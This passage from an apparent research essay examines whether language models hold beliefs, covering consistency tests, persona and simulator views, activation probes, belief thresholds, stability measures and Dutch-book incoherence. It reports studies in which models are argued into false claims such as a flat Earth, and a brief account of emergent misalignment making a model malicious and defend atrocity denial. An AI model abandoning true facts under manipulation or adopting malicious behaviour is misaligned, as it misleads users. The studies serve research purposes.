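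The proof applies only if the secret can vary while the visible text stays the same. A model that always chose "cat", or always took the first item on Luo and colleagues' list, could play consistently without any notes, so models could have done better than they did. Even so, a secret invented for a game is unlike most beliefs. A model's weights can store the fact that Paris is in France, but the secret is in neither the weights nor the conversation. Failing to stick to the secret is weak evidence that the model has no beliefs about Paris.

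Some failures in these games look like ordinary mistakes. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to think of an object and then asked up to 250 questions, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. Only 27 of 200 games ended without a contradiction. When the researchers named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings by weight, size and so on, the number rose only to 55. The contradictions in the other 145 games are what we would expect from something that reasons poorly, since GPT-4o had no secret to remember and nothing suggested a change of speaker.

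### Arguing a model out of a basic fact

People keep some firmly held beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for such beliefs in 16 models, eight available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. They tried to persuade each model of five false claims: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 5.

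Their arguments contained no evidence about the claim itself. They might say that the model was only repeating its training data, ask it to trust them as a friend, or use its earlier concessions against it. If it still resisted, they criticised its way of arguing. A model "capitulated" if it endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgement. Merely admitting uncertainty did not count.

Appeals to friendship or partnership were enough to make all the October models give way, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the February models resisted those appeals but eventually gave way to arguments about whether they could know anything at all. The researchers conclude that none of the five facts worked as a core commitment, because the models defended them only as long as they had a reply.

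This result shows that models can give up such facts, but it does not establish how often they do. Sokol and colleagues ran each test five times and counted it as a failure if the model capitulated even once. They did not report how many capitulations were endorsements or try the same script on people.

Random error is a poor explanation, since similar arguments worked on different models. A bad argument could have changed an agent's belief. But in one conversation GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat and then described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp in a vast room. A simulator playing a flat-earther would do the same, and so would an agent that was playing along. The researchers told the models not to merely entertain the claim and excluded answers presented as hypothetical, but they could not rule out that a model was pretending without saying so. Even a database might give this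 answer if the conversation had come to resemble flat-earthers' writing.

### Changes of speaker inside the network

Activations can help to separate these explanations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish true answers from false ones in Google's Gemma 3. They then gave the model a prewritten conversation in which an AI comes to claim that it is conscious. By the end, the probe's classifications of answers about the model's consciousness had reversed, while its classifications of answers about basic science had hardly changed.

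In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the verdicts switched as Gemma took each side. A science-fiction story about a conscious model had much less effect. We would expect this pattern from a simulator, because the verdicts follow the part the model is playing. The stable answers about science fit too, since both sides of that argument would agree that sound can't travel through a vacuum.

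Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that some roles have much less effect on what a model internally represents as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, and tested it on false statements that people of the time believed, such as the one about the aether. They put the probe's output on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Training the model on 300 in-character answers raised the score of these statements by only 0.05.

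The model's behaviour was similar. After it asserted one of the false statements, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It stood by the statement 14% of the time, compared with 65% for statements that were true both then and now. It often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character. This looks more like the behaviour of an actor with their own views than that of a simulator, which would have no views.

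Other kinds of training had a deeper effect. In emergent misalignment, training a model on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave maliciously in general. After this training, false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities scored 0.28 higher on the scale. The model defended its false claims 56% of the time and relied on them in later reasoning 82% of the time. A more thorough form of character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended 62% of its character's false beliefs.

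So a change of speaker sometimes alters the model's underlying view of the facts and sometimes doesn't. Lampinen and colleagues found large changes from conversation alone, possibly because their study used different models and topics from the other one. The probes may also have tracked something other than belief.

### Scoring one persona at a time

If beliefs belong to the speakers a model simulates, a fair test has to compare each speaker's answers only with that speaker's other answers. Suppose we ask a model about the aether in four wordings, and it says every time that the aether doesn't exist when acting as an ordinary assistant, but that it does when playing Darwin. The eight answers form 28 pairs, of which 12 match, so the paraphrase consistency is 43%. If we count only the 12 pairs that come from within one speaker, all of them match, and each speaker's consistency is 100%.

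A low consistency score across speakers is therefore not evidence against belief, just as a disagreement between two people doesn't show that neither believes anything. Entailment consistency should also be tested within a single speaker. If the assistant accepts that light needs no medium, we should ask the assistant about the consequences, not a simulated Darwin.

Researchers also have to decide which answers come from the same speaker. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which part of a language model would be the mind if it has one. A persona, in their terms, is a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs and values that a model can return to. They think the strongest candidates for the mind are:

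- the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation
- the instance-persona, which is the part of one conversation in which a single persona is active
- the model-persona, which is everything in the model that produces a given persona, in whatever conversation it appears.

These candidates lead to different tests:

| Where the mind is | Must a persona's answers in two conversations agree? | Must answers before and after a change of persona agree? |
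|---|---|---|
| Virtual instance | No | Yes, within one conversation |
| Instance-persona | No | No |
| Model-persona | Yes | No |

If Sokol and colleagues' arguments changed a model's persona, its statement that the Earth is flat would contradict its earlier answers only if the mind is the virtual instance. Beckmann and Butlin do not choose among the three candidates. Their strongest argument for the virtual instance is that the new persona still has access to what the model computed under the old one. Similarly, the railway worker Phineas Gage kept his memories when an accident changed his personality, and people usually regard him as the same person.

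The table covers only what we may count as a contradiction. We still expect the assistant's factual answers to agree between conversations, because they come from the same weights. Most users talk to a model's assistant persona, so a score for that persona is the most useful in practice.

### Blaming every contradiction on a new speaker

Scoring consistency within each persona could make the test impossible to fail. Whenever two answers conflict, someone who claims the model has beliefs could attribute the answers to different personas. If every answer is assigned its own persona, no persona can give conflicting answers.

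To prevent this, researchers have to establish which persona is speaking without looking at the answers they will score. The simplest way is to assign a persona in the prompt and keep it the same throughout. This isn't always enough, because a long conversation can move a model away from the persona its developers gave it.

Researchers can also identify the persona from activations, as Andreas's probe did with the encyclopedia's authors. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 characters and recorded the average activations for each. The characters differed mainly in how far they were from the ordinary assistant. Researchers can measure a model's position on this "assistant axis" during a conversation and see it drift.

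Beckmann and Butlin tested whether these activations help to determine the persona. They used a conversation that had led a Qwen model to describe itself as conscious. Without changing the text, they shifted the stored activations for the model's own earlier turns by about 15% towards the assistant. They then asked the model ten times who it was. With the original activations, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and with the shifted ones it called itself a language model every time. A persona is therefore not just a label that an examiner attaches to the answers afterwards.

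Once researchers have identified the personas, they could test the simulator explanation by dividing the same answers at random into groups of the same sizes and comparing the consistency scores. If answers are no more consistent within personas than within the random groups, changes of speaker don't explain the contradictions. Some existing cases already count against that explanation, because nothing in them suggests a new speaker. These include BeliefBank's four questions about oxygen and the games in which Huang and colleagues kept reminding GPT-4o of its object.

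This reply depends on personas having boundaries, and the evidence for that is limited. Beckmann and Butlin find partial support for three distinct personas: the assistant, a malicious one and one that claims to be conscious. They regard Darwin as a shallower role that the model can play without changing persona. If personas have no sharp boundaries, researchers will have to choose a cut-off, and should do so before seeing the scores. They should also use different questions to identify the persona than to test its beliefs.

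### What the database view gets right

A dictionary carries information but doesn't seem to know anything, like the tracks in the snow that Hofweber and colleagues describe. The psychologist Alison Gopnik similarly compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Seeing a model this way explains some errors simply. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup that names France as the champions. They see the model as playing a knowledgeable person in 2018, but an out-of-date almanac would give the same answer. The models that absorbed documents despite warnings that the documents were false also behaved more like a store of text than a careful reader.

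An obvious objection to the library view is that models write sentences that appear in no source. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) replies that new text can get its meaning from the text a model learned from, much as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. It considers new reference a harder problem, because here a model seems to refer to something that its sources never referred to. The library view has to become more complicated to account for this, and attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model predicts its behaviour better. If Dennett is right that something is a believer when attributing beliefs to it successfully predicts its behaviour, this is evidence that models have beliefs.

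Training for truthfulness is another reason to doubt that models are databases. Hase and colleagues argue that such training gives a model a goal beyond storing what its developers put in, which fits Hofweber and colleagues' account of belief as a state whose standard is truth. Hase and colleagues also cite a finding that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative, whereas a database stores whatever people enter. But nobody knows how far current training makes a model aim at truth rather than just reproduce its training text.

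A defender of the database view could say that human raters are just correcting entries, as an encyclopedia's editors do, and that only the editors aim at the truth. One test is to look at subjects the raters never touched, since correcting an encyclopedia's article on oxygen doesn't improve its article on platypuses. If training a model to be truthful about some subjects also made its answers about unrelated ones more accurate and consistent, the comparison with an encyclopedia would be much less convincing. Calanzone and colleagues' training had a limited effect of this kind on Macaw, but only for facts similar to those it was trained on.

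## How the threshold decides whether editable beliefs exist

After researchers settle whose answers to compare, they must decide how much agreement is enough. In 2021, Hase and colleagues admitted that one could reasonably demand higher scores than their models achieved before calling anything a belief. They still wrote about the models' beliefs because they thought a state can be more or less like a belief. This graded view is not enough when someone needs a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a model has any false beliefs for an editor to revise. That answer depends on which questions researchers ask the model, how much agreement they require, and whether they apply the requirement to each fact separately or to an average.

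### One set of answers, several verdicts

Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney rather than Canberra. Asked in ten different wordings, it answers "Sydney" nine times and "Canberra" once. We also ask it about four implications of the capital being Sydney. The model says that Australia's capital is on the coast, is in New South Wales and is the country's largest city, all of which fit Sydney. But it also says that the national parliament meets in Canberra, which doesn't fit.

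| What we count | Agreement | Majority rule | 90% rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten paraphrases | 90% | Belief | Belief | No belief |
| Pairs of paraphrases | 80% | Belief | No belief | No belief |
| Four implications | 75% | Belief | No belief | No belief |
| All fourteen answers | 86% | Belief | No belief | No belief |

The second row uses the paraphrase consistency score. The one stray answer disagrees with the other nine, so only 36 of the 45 pairs match, or 80%. Under the 90% rule, the model believes that Sydney is the capital only if we ignore the implications and count answers instead of pairs. With four implications, the 90% rule requires all four to hold, because three out of four is only 75%.

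Averaging across facts can also change the result. Suppose two models each answer 20 questions about each of 100 facts. The first gives one inconsistent answer about every fact. The second is perfectly consistent about 90 facts and evenly split on the other ten. Both average 95%, so a rule based only on the average gives the same result for both. If we apply the 90% rule to each fact, the first model has 100 beliefs and the second has 90. If we require unanimity, the first has none and the second still has 90.

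### The arithmetic of unanimity

Now suppose that each of a model's answers has a 95% chance of fitting a given belief, and that its errors are independent. It will pass n questions in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows:

| Number of questions | Chance of passing under unanimity | Chance of passing under the 90% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 81% |
| 20 | 36% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99% |

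Under unanimity, a model can stop counting as having a belief just because researchers ask more questions. Belief+ is the extreme case, since it requires a believer to accept every consequence of a proposition. Under the 90% rule, extra questions make this model more likely to qualify, because a few unlucky errors are less likely to put its score below the threshold.

Errors may not be independent, however. If they all fell on the same 5% of facts, the model would pass on the other 95% no matter how many questions we asked. The pass rate for 20 questions could therefore be anywhere between 36% and 95%, or lower if errors overlap less than they would by chance.

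The CRTBench results give some idea of how much errors cluster. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered 52.4% of the quantifier questions correctly. If its errors were independent, it would have answered all five questions correctly in about 4% of the five-question families, but Gu and Chen found that it did so in 20%.

The evidence from the whole battery is less clear. Multiplying GPT-5.4-mini's success rates on the four main kinds of reformulation predicts that it would get 57% of families entirely right, and it got 60.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 got 86.9%, compared with a prediction of 79%. These gaps may reflect clustering, but they could also arise because each success rate already requires the base question to be right, so multiplying the rates counts errors on that question several times.

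### Belief as high credence

Philosophers have long discussed a similar threshold for people. According to the Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, it is rational to believe a proposition if one's credence in it exceeds some threshold. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) traces the modern version to the philosopher Richard Foley. The thesis is an example of what *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) calls an acceptance rule, which takes a person's credences and returns their all-or-nothing beliefs.

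To apply the thesis to a language model, we need to know its credences, and different measures can put the same model on different sides of the threshold. If a model says yes with 60% probability, says no with 20%, and is otherwise evasive, the measure that Hofweber and colleagues use gives it a credence of 0.75. That is above a threshold of 0.7, while the raw 60%, which they consider too low, is below it.

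The Lockean thesis also allows a rational person to have beliefs that cannot all be true. David Makinson described the best-known case, the preface paradox, in 1965. Suppose a careful historian writes a book containing 300 claims and has a credence of 0.99 in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. With a threshold of 0.95, the historian believes every claim and also believes that at least one of them is false. These 301 beliefs are inconsistent, yet the credences behind them are coherent, and giving up any of the beliefs would seem unreasonable.

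A test that looked for contradictions among all of a model's beliefs at once could therefore fail a rational believer. But when the threshold is high, a rational believer cannot have a contradiction among only a few beliefs. If a set of claims cannot all be true, a coherent believer's doubts about them (1 minus the credence in each) must add up to at least 1. With a threshold of 0.9, each doubt is below 0.1, so a coherent believer's contradictions must involve at least 11 beliefs. With a threshold of 0.99, they must involve at least 101.

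The platypus example involved three claims: that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs and that no mammal does. If we read the last claim strictly, the three can't all be true, so anyone with coherent credences must be at most two-thirds sure of at least one of them. The preface paradox therefore can't justify accepting all three with high confidence, as a model might.

### Beliefs that withstand new information

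*Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, by Hans Rott, names two drawbacks of the Lockean thesis. It allows a person's beliefs to be inconsistent, as in the preface paradox, and it allows someone to believe two claims without believing their conjunction. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, someone with a credence of 0.92 in each of two independent claims believes both, but their credence that both are true is only about 0.85.

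Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, tries to avoid both problems by adding a condition. To count as belief, a credence must exceed the threshold and stay above it when the believer supposes anything else they have not already ruled out.

A lottery shows how demanding this is. If one of 1,000 tickets will win and we have no reason to favour any of them, our credence that ticket 7 will lose is 0.999. But if we suppose that the winner is either ticket 7 or ticket 8, that credence drops to 0.5. We could protect the belief by ruling out a win for either ticket, but then we would have to rule out every other ticket too, even though one must win. So on Leitgeb's account, we do not believe that ticket 7 will lose.

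In return, stable beliefs never contradict each other, and anyone who holds two of them also believes that both are true. The historian would have to stop believing some of the claims in the book, since the probability that they are all true is only 5%.

Rott objects that this condition leaves people with too few beliefs. As Douven and Rott explain, Rott calculated how often a random set of credences would produce any informative beliefs under different theories. A similar theory by Lin and Kelly produced them much more often than Leitgeb's did.

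### Measuring stability in language models

A belief is unstable in Leitgeb's sense if it fails under a single supposition, however many others it survives. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) replaces this all-or-nothing verdict with a score. Its example is a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The belief about Oslo is more fragile because the model has not ruled out something that conflicts with it.

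They measured this in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. The method has four steps:

1. A probe reads the model's activations for each statement and gives three probabilities, for "true", "false" and "neither". The researchers trained it on true statements, false ones and statements about invented things. Whichever probability is highest decides whether the model believes the statement, disbelieves it or suspends judgement.
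2. The threshold, t, is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the model believes.
3. The researchers pair each believed statement, P, with every other statement, x, that the model does not disbelieve. They run the sentence "Given x, P" through the model, and a second probe estimates the probability that it is true, written Pr(P | x).
4. The graded stability of P is the share of these pairings in which P stays above the threshold:

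γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (total number of x)

For example, Llama 3.1 8B believed 629 statements about cities and did not disbelieve 1,213, so the researchers tested each belief against the other 1,212. Under Leitgeb's original rule, a belief would have to survive every test. Even with an independent 99.9% chance of surviving each one, it would survive them all only about 30% of the time.

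Taking the threshold from the model's own beliefs avoids an arbitrary number, but the threshold can be low, because the highest of three probabilities can be just over one-third. The thresholds ranged from 0.357, for one model's beliefs about medicines, to 0.557, for another's beliefs about cities. At the lower end, a model can "believe" a statement even when the probe gives it less than a 50% probability of being true. The threshold also comes from the model's weakest belief, so one borderline statement can lower it for all the others.

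#### Results

The researchers averaged the stability of each model's beliefs. The median of these averages was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. Beliefs about cities had the highest median stability in 11 of the 12 models, and larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones.

A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Beliefs that were more stable than their probabilities would suggest in one model also tended to be more stable than expected in others, though only weakly, and the same was true of less stable beliefs. This may reflect something about the beliefs, or just that the researchers used the same statements and the same kind of probe for every model.

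The scores are harder to interpret than the example about Oslo suggests. Most pairings combine unrelated facts, such as the locations of two cities. Supposing that one is true should not make a rational believer doubt the other. An average score of 0.71 therefore suggests that irrelevant statements often push the estimate below the threshold.

The method may be part of the cause, because it counts doubts about x against P. Dies and colleagues also tried a second method that largely corrects for this. Its scores were much closer to 1, but its rankings of beliefs correlated positively with the first method's, so they trust the rankings more than the absolute values.

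#### Stability under challenge

The researchers tested whether stability predicts behaviour by matching beliefs with almost the same probability but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced" and a request to think again. They measured how much the probability of the original answer moved on average after each challenge.

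The less stable beliefs moved more than the more stable ones in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians of 1.1 percentage points for cities, 2.6 for medicines and 2.2 for words. The 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 cases, and in one other case it lay entirely on the side of zero where the more stable beliefs moved more.

The measure also counts movement in either direction, so a model that became more confident after a challenge would score as high as one that became less confident. The results are some evidence that stability matters to behaviour, but they are not enough to predict which answers a user could talk a model out of.

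#### Almost never coherent, but usually close

The same study shows how much can depend on a threshold. The researchers checked whether the probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P" could all come from one coherent set of credences. For example, in the logic they used, "Given x, P" cannot be more likely to be false than P. If the probe gives P a 0.1% chance of being false and "Given x, P" a 1% chance, the pair fails. In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs passed all the conditions exactly.

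They then calculated how much they would have to adjust the probabilities to make each pair coherent. The median adjustment was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words. These models have practically no editable beliefs if we demand exact coherence, but if we allow an error of 0.07, at least half of the pairs pass in a typical model.

Pairwise coherence is a weak standard, because credences can be consistent within every pair but inconsistent as a whole. A small adjustment could also move a belief across the threshold and change its stability score.

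### What the threshold does to editing

Suppose an editor corrects the model that usually answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The model then answers "Canberra" to all ten paraphrases and gives the right answer about all four implications. The editor has revised a false belief under the majority rule, but has created a new belief under unanimity, because the model had no belief about the capital before the edit.

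Suppose the edit is less successful, and the model still answers that the capital is on the coast. Under the majority rule, it again counts as having revised its belief, but under the unanimity rule it had no belief before the edit and has none after it.

A high threshold removes a larger share of false beliefs than of true ones, because models are less consistent when they are wrong. As a rough illustration, we can treat the early models' paraphrase consistency on zsRE (92% for right answers and 61% for wrong ones) as the chance that each new paraphrase gets the original answer again. If these chances are independent, 43% of right answers would stay the same across ten more paraphrases, but only 0.7% of wrong ones would. Both figures would be higher if consistency clustered in certain answers, but a high threshold would still remove wrong answers faster than right ones.

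Developers mostly want to edit wrong answers, so with a high threshold they will find few false beliefs to revise, and most successful corrections will create a belief where the model had none. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that an edit can make answers consistent even when they were completely inconsistent before. The false beliefs that meet a high threshold may be the most important to correct, since users will encounter them however they word the question.

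A high threshold also makes it harder for an edit to count as successful. After the edits to the viper statements, the models got 75.5% of the consequences right. If each edit had four such consequences and success on each was independent, the models would get all four right after only 32% of edits.

Editing a belief requires changing a model's answer to the original question and also its answers about paraphrases and consequences. A very low threshold counts a single answer as a belief. This makes editing look almost trivial, because ordinary training on one example changed at least 98% of the target answers in the 2021 experiments. That result shows only that developers can change a model's answer to one question.

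Any threshold in between gives odd results near it. If the threshold is 90%, an edit that raises agreement from 89% to 91% counts as creating a belief, while one that raises it from 10% to 85% does not. Researchers can avoid this by reporting agreement with both the old answer and the new one, before and after the edit. If they also want to say whether they revised a belief or created one, they should use the same questions and the same threshold both times.

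### Choosing a threshold

Researchers could require only as much consistency from models as people show. Hase and colleagues point out that strict definitions of belief would exclude many beliefs that people sincerely express. With a human threshold, researchers would not deny that models have beliefs because of a degree of inconsistency that people also show.

A fair comparison between people and models would be difficult, though. A person who hears ten versions of a question in a row will notice the repetition and try to stay consistent, but a model that gets each version in a new conversation cannot. Researchers would have to spread a person's questions over weeks or mix them with many others. People's consistency also varies by subject, so there may be no single human score to compare against.

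On Dennett's view, the natural standard is predictive value. Researchers could attribute beliefs from the answers to some of the questions and see which threshold best predicts the answers to the rest. This would at least give them a reason for their choice of threshold.

But applying any threshold discards information. Under the majority rule, a model that answers "Sydney" in 51% of wordings and one that does so in 99% both believe that Sydney is the capital, yet we should expect them to behave very differently. Smolin and Wilder predicted models' decisions from a credence without deciding whether it was high enough to count as a belief. For prediction, it is usually better to keep the percentage or credence than to reduce it to whether the model has the belief.

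The threshold could also depend on what is at stake. Suppose we will gain g by relying on a belief if it is there and lose c if it is not. Relying on it is worthwhile if the probability that it is there is above

c / (c + g)

If a mistake is 19 times as bad as a success is good, the threshold is 0.95. A developer who needs to know whether a model has really lost a false belief about a drug dose should therefore demand more evidence than someone writing a quiz.

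This is a sensible way to decide when to rely on a model, but it doesn't tell us what the model believes. The model does not gain or lose a belief about the drug when we learn that a mistake would be more serious.

### Measuring incoherence without a threshold

Another approach is to measure only how incoherent a model is. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) does this by treating a model's probabilities as prices for bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and it exists only if the probabilities are incoherent.

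In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the adjacent range, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. At these prices, someone who buys a third of a bet on each range and sells a third of a bet on the combined range pays 0.2611 and receives 0.2722. The payouts cancel out whatever the stock does, leaving a guaranteed profit of 0.0111.

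Their measure of incoherence is the largest possible profit for a total stake of 1. The whole set can be made coherent by changing each probability by at most this amount, and no smaller limit would work. Here, changing each of the three probabilities by 0.0111 is enough.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 events of this kind, with each question in a separate conversation. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models were generally more accurate (the rank correlation was 0.91), even though the measure doesn't use the events' actual outcomes.

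This removes the need for a threshold, but researchers still have to choose the questions. Adding events to the set never lowers the profit, and irrelevant details in the prompt can raise it tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent, so a low score doesn't mean that the model is sensible.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) defines understanding using the same idea. A model understands a set of claims to degree (k, ε) if nobody can make a guaranteed profit of more than ε by betting on up to k related claims. The definition comes in degrees because checking a large set of claims for full coherence is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays practical as the set grows. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no verdict still has to choose k and ε, which together act as a threshold.

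Dragonevskiy also proves that a perfect simulator of conflicting authors will be vulnerable to such bets. Suppose half the authors in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. A model that predicts the text perfectly might give the claim a probability of 0.8 in the first style and 0.2 in the second. Someone who buys a bet at 0.2 and sells it at 0.8 makes 0.6 whether or not the claim is true. Making the model larger would not help, because it already predicts correctly. But the model may be consistent if we score each speaker separately.

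In Dragonevskiy's experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, near-zero incoherence coincided with near-total confidence on most questions. If a model always gives a claim a probability of 1 and its negation a probability of 0, no set of bets on the two can guarantee it a loss, even if it has no good reason for its certainty.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect when they measured one model's confidence in different ways. They used two-step questions, such as where the director of *Jaws* was born. A model should be at least as confident about where Steven Spielberg was born, since that question leaves out the first step. When they measured confidence by sampling 16 answers and counting how many agreed, the model was more confident about the two-step question in 31% of cases. When they asked the model to state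 its confidence, this happened in only 4.9% of cases, because its stated confidence was nearly always close to certainty.

The sampling method estimates the model's confidence from only 16 samples, so some of the apparent incoherence is probably noise. It found an average difference of 0.163 between the model's confidence in two paraphrases, but chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.14 if the model's true confidence were 0.5 for both.

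### In-between believing

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *In-Between Believing* (2001) that people are often in a state that we can't accurately describe either as believing something or as failing to believe it. For example, someone may sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but regularly act as if they were not.

Moore (2023) rejects Schwitzgebel's account of belief but discusses another of these cases in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. Ben reads an email saying that a bridge is closed and tells his wife, but later sets off towards the bridge as usual. It seems wrong to insist that Ben either believes the bridge is closed or does not.

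Schwitzgebel argues in *How in Between Cases of Belief Differ* (2015) that believing something means being disposed to act, think and feel roughly as a typical believer would. Ben has some of these dispositions and lacks others. Once we have listed which he has and which he lacks, there is no further fact about what he really believes.

Being in between believing and not believing a claim is different from being unsure of it, so degrees of belief don't describe such cases as well as some critics say. If someone asked Ben about the bridge, he might say without any doubt that it was closed. Similarly, a model that gives a claim a credence of 0.6 in every wording is consistently unsure, while one that is certain the claim is true in six wordings and certain it is false in four is in between. Averaging the second model's answers would also give 0.6 and hide the difference.

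This description suits some edited models, such as the one that Slocum and colleagues trained to accept a false law of gravity. We can say that the edit changed how the model solves physics problems but not how it judges physics texts, without choosing a threshold for whether the edit worked. A developer can then see which of the model's uses the edit has reached and which still need work.
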